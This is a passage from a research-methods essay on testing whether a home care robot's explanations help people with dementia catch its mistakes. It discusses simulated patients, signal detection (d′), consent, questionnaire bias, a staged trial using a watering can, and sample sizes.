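Several teams have built simulated patients, mostly to train clinicians. *DemMA* (2026) describes one whose confusion develops over a conversation according to the type and stage of dementia. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) presents another simulation of cognitively impaired patients. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) describes an earlier virtual patient built from anonymised clinical records. Its automatic scores for learners correlated with human assessments, but it had no body. That limitation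 would matter even more in training a robot, because a user may answer the robot with an action, such as reaching for a lid.

A care-robot project shows how little such checks can prove. In *MEMOR-E*, a paper about a robot dog of the same name, Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake (2026) had a language model play nine fictional people at three stages of Alzheimer's. The simulated patients made more mistakes at later stages, but their instructions required this, so the result doesn't show that real patients would make the same mistakes.

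In another part of the project, the researchers trained software to tell the speech of people with Alzheimer's from that of healthy people. When both groups were real people, it was right 79% of the time. On three tasks where a language model had written the healthy people's answers, the software was right every time. Smaili and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to quirks of the artificial data. A robot trained on simulated listeners could likewise learn to give answers that fit the quirks of the simulation.

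Simulated patients for training clinicians have to talk like people with dementia, but a robot learning to explain itself needs a simulated listener that misunderstands as they do. A language model may process a complicated sentence correctly and still produce a confused reply. One way to check for this would be to test it on new sentences like those in the 2023 listening experiment. A useful simulation should have more trouble with nested sentences than with active ones of similar length, as the people with Alzheimer's did, and extra pauses shouldn't help it.

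Until a simulated user passes such tests for several kinds of dementia, its scores are a poor basis for the comprehension term in the reward. It can still reveal faults in the robot's answers with little effort, by asking the same question 20 times, stopping mid-sentence or saying "I had them... no, I didn't." Real people then need to try the answers that showed no faults.

In dementia care, Zhao and colleagues compared software estimates of how engaged someone is in a conversation with human observers' ratings. But engagement doesn't show that an explanation is true, since people can also be thoroughly engaged by a false one.

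### Learning one person's ways

A robot that lives with Ms Hall can learn that she hears better on her left side and says "pills" when she is upset. It could also try to keep track of what she already knows. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, store the points a robot has explained to each user and estimate the chance that the user still remembers them after time t:

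P = e^(−λt)

A larger λ means faster forgetting, and designers can set it differently for older users. If Ms Hall has a 50% chance of remembering an answer after 10 minutes, λ is about 0.069 per minute, and her chance of remembering it after 30 minutes is 12.5%. The robot gives less detail when P is high.

The researchers tested this on invented conversations with a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. It worked best when one language model wrote the full explanation and a second shortened it, because the answer then became shorter only if the user had learned something relevant. Software could also check the full explanation before the second model shortens it.

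But the system counts a point as learned once the robot has explained it, and Ms Hall may not have followed the explanation at the time. It also prompts the model to mention earlier explanations after several weeks, which would bring back "As I told you". For her, the system's estimate of what she knows should affect only extra details, such as the time the lid opened. Every answer should still give the reason, state the doubt and offer to look in the box.

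Learning from her reactions carries a subtler risk. Suppose the robot tries each of two answers on 20 mornings, and its record is wrong on five mornings in each set. After "Your son set this up, so there's no need to worry," she objects once. After the target answer she objects six times, including all five times the record is wrong. A robot that treated objections as failures would choose the first answer, even though at least four of the five wrong records went unchallenged after it.

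The robot should instead learn from how many of its mistakes are discovered, and accept that some objections will be unfounded. Her son's ratings are no better a guide than her silence, since he may prefer whichever answer stops her ringing him at work.

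## How could adequacy be tested with the people concerned?

Watching what Ms Hall does after the robot answers is a more informative test of whether she understood than asking her. The main thing to watch for is whether she objects when the robot is wrong and lets it carry on when it is right. Asking her is simplest, but she may say yes because the answer sounded sensible or because she doesn't want to seem confused.

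### Feeling sure and being right

People without dementia also misjudge how much they understand. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a finding by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, whose participants felt they knew how things like bicycles and zips worked until they had to explain them in detail. Chromik and colleagues found that people who had read an AI system's explanations of itself similarly felt they understood the system but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

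*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) compared how predictable people found a program with how well they could predict it. The researchers asked 200 people online, with a mean age of 43, to predict how the program would judge the sentiment of sentences and to rate its predictability. The ratings barely correlated with the number of correct predictions (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When the researchers made the program more random, people predicted it less accurately but didn't find it any less predictable.

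In a fuller analysis that accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it moderately better, but people who trusted it more predicted it worse. A high trust score could therefore be a sign that someone predicts the program poorly.

An explanation can also satisfy people without telling them anything. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) traces this idea to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies". A real reason, being in a rush, did no better than this empty one. When the request was larger, the empty reason worked no better than giving none.

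Shymanski and colleagues tested the effect of empty explanations from an AI adviser. They asked 189 people online to choose when fictional Americans should start claiming a state pension. During practice, one group received useful explanations, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Another group received empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, and a third received none.

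In a test without any help, the choices of the group given useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.5 years, against 3.1 for the group given empty explanations and 2.9 for the group given none. The useful group did significantly better than the empty group, yet the two were equally satisfied with the adviser. People who had done well in the test rated their adviser's explanations as more helpful, whichever kind they had received. Participants filled in the questionnaire after seeing their results, so researchers would do better to collect ratings before people learn how they did.

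High marks for writing are not a reliable guide either. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used language models as stand-ins for people reading well-written explanations of electricity forecasts. Across 2,730 judgements, the explanations raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and a control test suggested that the mere presence of text was responsible. This is weak evidence about people, but it is a reason not to rely on one language model to certify that another's answers are helpful.

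For Ms Hall, an empty reason would be "I moved your tablets because I was putting them away." It is true, grammatical and easy to follow, and she might be content with it.

### What the standard measures capture

The best-known set of measures comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). The paper hypothesizes that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model, or understanding of how the system works. A better mental model should then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Because these links are hypotheses, each step needs its own measure. The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), groups the measures into six kinds.

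| Measure | What researchers collect | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness checklist | Seven yes-or-no judgements by experts who did not create the explanation | Whether the explanation looks clear, complete and usable on paper |
| Satisfaction scale | Eight ratings from 1 to 5 by users | Whether users feel that they understand |
| Mental-model tasks | Users' own explanations, predictions or diagrams | What users believe about how the system works |
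| Curiosity checklist | Which of six reasons led the user to ask | What the user wanted to know |
| Trust scales | Ratings, preferably repeated over time | Whether users feel they can rely on the system |
| Performance | Successes, errors, speed and how easily users can correct the machine | Whether the person and the machine do the job well together |

The satisfaction scale is quick to use and remains popular. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for example, uses it. The scale's statements cover whether the explanation is understandable, detailed enough and useful for the person's goals, and whether it shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it. But the scale records only the user's impression, so Ms Hall could give full marks to "I was tidying the table."

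The evidence for the scale is also limited for this purpose. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of AI researchers whether its statements were suitable. Eight students and junior researchers then used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things such as cruise control. They gave the good ones higher scores, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. None of this shows that someone with dementia could rate eight statements on a five-point scale.

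Trust scales have a different problem, because a high score may reflect self-doubt. Hoffman and colleagues review one that gives people a higher score if they agree that, when uncertain about a decision, they believe "the system rather than myself". If Ms Hall agreed, that would be a warning, since people who doubt their memory may defer to a faulty record.

The curiosity checklist is more useful because it separates some of the meanings of "why". People can tick that they want to know what the AI just did, what it will do next, or what it would have done if something had been different. None of the six options covers who gave the robot permission, so a version for home robots should add that option.

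Ratings still have some use. A person who finds the robot's voice unbearable will switch it off, however accurate its answers. Researchers should ask about such preferences separately and more than once, because some of Love and colleagues' participants expressed different preferences at home and in the focus groups.

### Five tasks for Ms Hall

In a performance measure, the person does a task instead of answering "Did you understand?" For the robot's answer about the pill box, five tasks cover most of what matters.

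| Task | Question or situation | What a good result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the reason | "Why did the robot move your box?" | That the reason is true |
| Predict the robot | "If you open the lid tomorrow and take nothing, where will the box go?" | That she could stop it |
| Choose a safe next step | The robot brings back the box, and she decides what to do | That she followed the reason |
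| Recall the answer | The same question after ten minutes and the next day | That the answer helped when she needed it |
| Dispute the action | The robot is sometimes right and sometimes wrong | Which words helped her decide |

Hoffman and colleagues suggest breaking an explanation into separate claims and counting how many the user reproduces. The robot's answer contains four claims: it thought Ms Hall had taken her tablets, it put the box away for that reason, the lid opened, and it didn't see her take any. If she says, "It thought I'd had them, but it wasn't sure," she has grasped the parts that matter, even though she left out the lid. Someone who can't find the words could pick from photographs or act out what happened with the box.

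The prediction task checks whether Ms Hall has drawn the right general conclusion from one answer. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes research in which people formed mistaken beliefs about a whole system from an explanation of a single decision. Ms Hall might conclude from "I didn't see you take any" that the robot always waits until it sees her swallow. She would then expect the box to stay on the table tomorrow, although the robot would move it as soon as the lid opened. With two photographs to choose from, she has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, so one right answer proves little. Her chance of guessing four in a row is 1 in 16.

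Choosing a safe next step may be the fairest task for someone with little language. Looking in today's compartment or asking for help would be safe, while taking tomorrow's tablets would not. A tester can score her choice without asking her to explain anything. The task also guards against a mistake that *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes, in which people confuse feeling that they understand a system with being able to change what it does. Testers should therefore check that she can stop the robot, by voice and with the button.

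A tester should give recall the least weight of any measure. An answer can help Ms Hall at 8.10 even if she has forgotten it by 8.20, and a low recall score mainly shows that the robot will have to repeat itself. Her feelings about the answer may last longer than her memory of it. In a 2014 study, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel showed sad and happy films to people with Alzheimer's disease, whose feelings outlasted their memory of the films. The tester should therefore note whether Ms Hall seems upset later, even if she can't say why.

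### Right and wrong disputes

The dispute task comes closest to measuring whether an answer protects her. Counting her objections is not enough, because someone who disputes everything will catch every mistake and someone who never objects will cause no false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two situations apart, combines two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

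The hit rate is the share of the robot's wrong actions that she disputes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its right actions that she disputes. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If she disputes right and wrong actions equally often, d′ is 0, and a higher d′ means she is better at telling them apart.

Suppose that researchers compare a plain answer with a warmer one. These figures are invented.

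| Answer | Wrong actions disputed | Right actions disputed | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 20% | 0.524 − (−0.842) | 1.37 |
| Warmer | 40% | 15% | −0.253 − (−1.036) | 0.78 |

People who hear the warmer answer are worse at telling the robot's mistakes from its correct actions. They let 60% of the mistakes pass, compared with 30% for people who hear the plain answer. They also object less often to correct actions and might well like the warmer answer more, so a maker that looked only at complaints and satisfaction would choose it. Warmth does not necessarily have this effect, and Mathur and colleagues did not test for it in their experiment on tone.

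Researchers should report how often people dispute wrong actions and how often they dispute right ones, as well as d′, because a very compliant person can have a reasonable d′ and still be unsafe. Someone who disputes 16% of wrong actions and 2% of right ones has a d′ of about 1.06, yet leaves about five in six wrong actions unchallenged.

The robot's error rate in ordinary use also matters. If it makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 mornings, people who hear the plain answer will dispute 21 of them, along with 194 correct actions. People who hear the warmer answer will dispute 12 mistakes and about 146 correct actions. The plain answer therefore leads to the discovery of nine more mistakes, but also to about 50 more unnecessary checks. That is worthwhile if a check means looking in a box, but not if each check takes a nurse an hour.

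*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) shows why the distinction matters. In the study, school leavers judged an AI system's answers to hard science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. Each of five groups saw a different kind of explanation or none. In the table, a hit means accepting a right answer, a false alarm means accepting a wrong one, and d′ is calculated from the published rates.

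| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | – |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72.4% |

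People most often found the one-sided argument helpful, but it also led them to accept the most wrong answers. The d′ values don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the full reasoning did about as well. But the full reasoning also made people more willing to accept answers in general, while the two-sided explanation reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted.

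Each group had 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The participants were also much younger than Ms Hall and had no stated memory problems. Still, the result somewhat supports her robot's answer, which also gives evidence on both sides.

### Consent that continues

A study of these answers has to include people who may have difficulty consenting to it. In England and Wales, sections 30 to 34 of the Mental Capacity Act allow research with people who cannot consent only if an ethics committee or similar body approves the project and it concerns the condition that impairs them or its treatment. Researchers must also show that they couldn't do the work as effectively with only people who can consent. They must consult someone who knows the person, and must normally stop doing anything the person appears to object to.

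Akinrintoyo and Salomons were more cautious in their week-long home trial. Dementia care managers helped them recruit nine people with the capacity to give informed consent, and partners also consented where applicable. This avoids a difficult decision but excludes the people who may be least able to challenge a robot.

Researchers also need to keep checking for consent after the participant signs a form on the first day. The nursing researcher Jan Dewing described a method for this, called process consent, in 2007. Researchers learn from people who know the participant how that person usually shows comfort or reluctance, and then look for agreement at every stage. If Ms Hall turns her chair away from the robot or keeps asking when the visitors are leaving, the session should end, even if she signed a form that morning or her son says she enjoyed it last time.

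### Yes, no and don't know

Some participants agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. In 1981 the psychologist Carol Sigelman and colleagues reported that people with intellectual disabilities often answered yes to both of two opposite questions. People with dementia may do the same to please a visitor or to hide that they have lost track of the conversation. A participant can answer yes to "Did you understand why the robot moved the box?" without having understood. Asking "Where will the box go tomorrow, the table or the cupboard?" avoids this problem, although some people will repeat whichever place they heard last. Testers should vary the order of the options and include some questions to which the right answer is no.

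Questionnaires can miss serious doubts. In Akinrintoyo and Salomons's trial, all eight people who answered a questionnaire about robots gave the lowest possible score for negative trust and attitudes. Yet when one man was asked in conversation whether he trusted robots, his answer began "No. Definitely not", and a woman wanted to know whether her name was going to be "everywhere". Politeness might explain the scores, or some participants may have found negatively worded statements confusing.

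The trial's usability score averaged 80.8 out of 100, well above the usual benchmark of 68, but only six of the nine people provided complete answers. Of the other three, one had never managed a session with the robot and another had completed only one. Researchers who test explanations should therefore report what happened to everyone who started, including those who gave up.

Pictures can make answering easier. Hoffman and colleagues list a task in which people choose the explanation or diagram that best fits what they believe. For Ms Hall, a tester could lay out two photographs of her kitchen, one with the box on the table and one with it in the cupboard. She should first practise with an easy question, such as which photograph shows her kettle. The tester should swap the photographs between questions, in case she always points to the one on the right, and should accept "I don't know"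 as an answer.

### Tired people and helpful relatives

Fatigue can look like a failure to understand. One man's partner asked Akinrintoyo and Salomons to cut his sessions from 30 minutes to 15 because she worried that he couldn't concentrate. Tests of an answer should last no more than 15 minutes, with the most important task early. Ability also changes from day to day, and some people become more confused in the late afternoon. A tester should visit at similar times, repeat the task on different days, and record whether the person has slept badly or is in pain, so that the effects of a bad night aren't mistaken for a fault in the answer.

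A person's actions can be more reliable evidence than her words. Ms Hall may reach for the box, push the robot away or look to her son for help. Two observers should score videos of these actions separately, without knowing which kind of answer researchers were testing. Software may eventually reduce this work, but engagement measures like those of Zhao and colleagues would not be enough, because the test is about what she does in response to the robot's action.

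Relatives make testing possible but also complicate it. Carers in Akinrintoyo and Salomons's trial often answered alongside the person with dementia. If Ms Hall's son says, "Mum, look in the box," before she has responded, the test measures his understanding instead of hers. He should let her answer first unless she is upset or at risk, and observers should record any help he gives.

Relatives may also disagree with the participant about how a session went. Rebecca Logsdon and colleagues found that many people with Alzheimer's could rate their own quality of life reliably, and that their carers tended to rate it lower. If Ms Hall says the robot's answer was fine and her son says it upset her, researchers should report both accounts and look at the video. He may know her signs of distress better than they do, but he may also want to keep a robot that saves him a journey.

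### A staged protocol

The following protocol combines these methods, and the numbers of visits and trials are suggestions. It starts where mistakes are easiest to find and moves into people's homes only if the earlier stages go well.

| Stage | Who takes part | What they do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log check | Engineers and independent experts | Compare each kind of answer with the event log and with tests of what caused the action | The evidence supports every claim in the answer |
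| Trying out the tasks | 10 to 12 people with different levels of impairment, and care partners | Test the photographs, objects and wording | Most people can show what they think in some way |
| Practice room | People with MCI, mild dementia and moderate dementia | Respond to right and wrong robot actions with a researcher present | People can dispute actions without lasting distress |
| Home | New participants at the same levels | Repeat the tasks at two visits a week for four weeks | |

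Researchers should not test planted errors with real medicine, but they can test them safely with a watering can. Suppose that whenever someone lifts the can, the robot records the plant as watered and then puts the can away. In some trials the researcher asks the participant to water the plant, so the robot is right, and in others only to pass the can, so the robot is wrong. She can check the robot's record by feeling the soil, much as Ms Hall can look in her pill box.

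This setup also lets the robot explain its mistake faithfully, because the mistake comes from a real rule and a real sensor. If researchers secretly told the robot to take the can, "I thought you had watered the plant" would be a false explanation.

Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three answers:

| Arm | What the robot says when she asks why |
|---|---|
| No answer | "I can't answer questions today." |
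| Empty reason | "I moved the can because I was putting it away." |
| Faithful answer | "I thought you had watered the plant, so I put the can away. The can moved, but I didn't see you water anything." |

In every arm, the robot would then wait ten seconds before asking, "Shall we feel the soil?" The pause shows how the answer alone affects what the participant does, since the question might prompt the same behavior in all three arms. If the faithful answer does no better than the empty one, people are probably responding to something that sounds like an explanation and ignoring its content.

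A maker could later test the trade-off in the d′ example by adding a warmer version of the faithful answer. The experiment should exclude anything that affects a participant's safety, and she should always get the best available answer about it.

The errors could make someone trust her memory even less, so they need careful handling. Love and colleagues told their participants beforehand that the robot might fail, and explained the study's aims afterwards. Researchers here should do the same, and correct each mistake within minutes by saying, "You were right. The plant was dry, and the robot got it wrong." The warning may make people more suspicious, but it should do so in all three arms.

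Love and colleagues also staged their failures in the same order for everyone, so tiredness or growing familiarity could have affected the reactions. Randomizing the order for each person would avoid this problem. Errors should occur in fewer than half the trials, because people might otherwise learn to object automatically. At home, two trials at each of eight visits would give 16 per person, of which four might contain errors.

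Repeated visits would also show whether people still respond to the explanation once the robot is no longer new to them. Researchers could ask what they remember of it later in the same visit and at the start of the next.

After each visit, an engineer would compare the robot's words with the event log. The researcher's note of who watered the plant would show whether each dispute was justified, because the log might contain the error being tested. An unfaithful answer should count as a failure even if the participant understood it. If the log doesn't show what caused the action, researchers should report that trial separately, since they can't tell whether the answer was faithful.

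Researchers should report results separately for people with MCI, mild dementia and moderate dementia, and should group them by a standard clinical assessment instead of their own impressions. An average across the groups could hide the fact that an answer works well for people with MCI but confuses everyone else. Researchers should also publish each person's results anonymously, because two people at the same stage can differ greatly.

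### How many people would it take?

Suppose people dispute 70% of errors after the faithful answer and 40% after the empty one. If each person faced a single error, researchers would need about 42 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Showing each person four errors would reduce that number by less than a factor of four, because someone who disputes one error is more likely to dispute the next. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.3, four errors provide about as much information as two independent ones, and researchers would need about 20 people in each arm.

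Three arms would then need 60 people at one level of impairment, or 180 across all three levels. If a third dropped out, researchers would have to recruit 270. To detect a smaller difference, such as 70% versus 55%, they would need nearly 80 people per arm, even with four errors each.

These numbers are far larger than those in most studies on the subject. In Akinrintoyo and Salomons's study, the nine participants missed 37 planned sessions in a week, most often because a carer was unavailable (ten sessions) or the technology failed (eight). Eight visits to each of sixty people would total 480. With ten robots, the four-week home stage would take at least 24 weeks, before counting repairs, illness and holidays.

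A first trial could reasonably focus on mild dementia and compare only the empty and faithful answers. About 40 people would need to complete it. Alternatively, each person could try both answers on different days in the practice room. That would need fewer people, but what they learned from one answer could affect their response to the other.

People with moderate dementia should take part from the beginning, even if there are too few of them to compare the arms. With ten people and four errors each, a measured hit rate of 70% could reflect a true rate of about 50% to 90%, which is too wide a range to rank two answers. But if eight of the ten pushed the robot away whenever it began to speak, researchers would know they had to change it.

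Small studies make d′ unstable too. If someone disputes all four errors, her hit rate is 100%, and the z-score for that rate has no finite value. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of disputes and 1 to the number of trials, which changes four out of four to 4.5 out of five, or 90%. With so few trials, the correction can noticeably change the result, so researchers should publish the raw counts and use a statistical model that combines people without treating their responses as independent.

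Somebody also has to decide what score is good enough. Hoffman and colleagues note that a 90% success rate would be poor for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome and miraculous for one who operates on spines. Likewise, the acceptable rate of missed errors is lower for a robot that handles heart tablets than for one that handles watering cans. People with dementia, care partners and clinicians should help set the limit before anyone sees the results, because afterwards a maker will be tempted to choose one that its robot has already met.
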